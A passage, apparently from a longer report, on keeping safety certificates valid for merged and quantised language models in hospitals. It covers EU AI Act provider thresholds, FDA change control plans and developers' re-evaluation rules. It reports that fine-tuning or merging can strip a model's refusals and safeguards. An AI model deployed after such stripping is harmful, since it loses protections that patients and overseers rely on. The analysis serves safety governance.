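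A quantised merge may still be safe. Rounding errors go in many directions and partly cancel, and the chat models that Peng and colleagues tested tolerated a fair amount of random noise. But without a proof that covers every rounding error, if a hospital will run a 4-bit version, the supplier should quantise first and test the resulting file.

### Merging it again

Suppose the hospital's IT department takes the certified model and averages it with a nursing model C. The result is

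0.5 (0.7 θ_A + 0.3 θ_B) + 0.5 θ_C = 0.35 θ_A + 0.15 θ_B + 0.5 θ_C

Half of each weight now comes from model C, which the certificate doesn't list. Testing C for safety would not solve the problem, because the new merge would again be an untested model between two tested ones.

The one exception is a linear merge of two models from a certified range of α, because the result is also in that range. For example, a certificate for every α from 0 to 0.4 already covers the average of the models at 0.1 and 0.3, which is the model at 0.2. A certificate for a list of presets usually doesn't cover the average of two of them, because that average usually isn't on the list.

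Small repeated merges can also move a model outside its certified range without anyone noticing. Suppose the certificate covers values of α, the fraction of the way from parent A to parent B, up to 0.4. If the supplier starts from A and moves the model a tenth of the remaining way towards B at each update, α after k updates is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. It is 0.34 after four updates and 0.41 after five, so the fifth update takes the model outside the range even though it is the smallest so far. The certificate should therefore record α relative to the original parents, not the previous release.

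Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that a safety-critical product needs a complete re-evaluation after an update unless a guarantee covers the update in advance. Re-evaluation can be too slow or expensive, or impossible because the necessary data are no longer available. They suggest that a proven region of weights could also support enforceable terms of use. For instance, a supplier could let hospitals modify the model as long as its weights stayed inside the region.

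### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, to document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models have some exemptions. Under the Act, a modification can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes its provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model.

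The Commission approximates training computation as six operations per weight per token of training text. If A has seven billion weights and its developer trained it on ten trillion tokens, training took 4.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 1.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of clinical text takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original training. The merge takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ operations, and the threshold is nearly seven trillion times larger.

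If the supplier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The hospital's merge is far below both.

The European Commission's guidelines list merging and quantisation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, though the rule on modifiers doesn't mention merging. The Commission therefore treats everything the original provider does after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model. If the chat model's developer made the medical merge itself, the result would legally be the same model, but it would still need new safety tests.

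The other mention concerns the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The computation that trained the merged weights counts toward this total, but the guidelines don't specify how to count pretraining that the parents share. If two fine-tunes come from a base that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, their merge exceeds the threshold only if the base counts twice. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the computation happened only once.

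It is also unclear whether a parent's training counts towards the one-third criterion. Counting it would make no difference for the hospital, because it would add only the fine-tuning that produced B. But if someone merged A with a separately pretrained model of the same size, counting that model's training would add about as much computation as A's own training, and that person could become a provider through a merge that takes a few minutes. Both readings are inferences.

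### Little computation, large changes

The one-third criterion is poorly suited to merging. The European Commission sets it relative to the original model's computation because modifications typically involve training on more data, which takes more computation in a larger model. A merge needs no further training, and its effect depends on which weights it combines. In tests by Farn and colleagues, medical fine-tuning removed much of Llama 3's safety and a linear merge restored most of it, though both changes almost certainly used far less computation than the threshold.

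A regulator could instead run the original and modified models on the same prompts and measure how much their answers differ. This comparison would detect a merge that stopped refusing, but the regulator would still have to decide how large a difference makes the merge a new model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation, but the guidelines call this threshold indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. Under the guidelines, the Commission could perhaps treat a merge that removed the safeguards of a very capable model as a significant change in systemic risk, however little computation it used. This is also an inference. Neither document is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

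A supplier that became the provider would have to document only the modification and its new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the supplier would also have to notify the Commission and, among other duties, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 without suspending the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the publication date of the guidelines on general-purpose AI as 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document, so the later date is more likely a misprint than a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to updating the Act's compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged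 it to.

Europe also has no official standard on which to base a certificate. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

The rules on the finished product may matter more for the hospital. A supplier that builds someone else's model into a product can be the provider of that AI system without being the provider of the model. If the product counts as a high-risk medical device, the Act's main requirements for it apply from August 2028. Mondaq reports that, under the amended Act, if a substantial modification makes another company the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. This would help anyone certifying a merge, but whether a merge is a substantial modification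 would depend on the case.

### Approving changes in advance in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress created this option in 2022. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with its device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new submission. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI asks for three things:

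- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The changes have to be specific, and the device has to stay within its intended use.

If the hospital's product counts as a device, its plan might allow a new merge each year with an updated medical model, at an α between 0.2 and 0.4. Before each release, the manufacturer would draw 500 fresh requests, apply the same pass rule as in the sample certificate, and withhold any merge that failed. The FDA developed these plans for retraining and similar updates, so extending them to merges is an inference.

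Such a plan guarantees less than a certificate covering every α from 0.2 to 0.4. It sets out an approved way to test future models, and each model must still pass before it is used with patients. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need to bound how fast safety changes with α. The plan suits scheduled releases better than a slider, which lets users choose untested models.

### Frontier developers' own rules

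Developers of the most capable models have published rules for when to re-evaluate a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covered changes in deployment, such as releasing the weights, that made earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards inapplicable.

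These triggers mostly concern new capabilities. A merge that kept its parents' skills but refused fewer requests might not have met any of them, although OpenAI's clause on outdated reports could arguably have covered it. This is an inference about the 2025 versions, and developers revise these documents often. The commitments also cover only a company's own models, so they don't oblige a hospital supplier to test a merge it made from downloaded weights.
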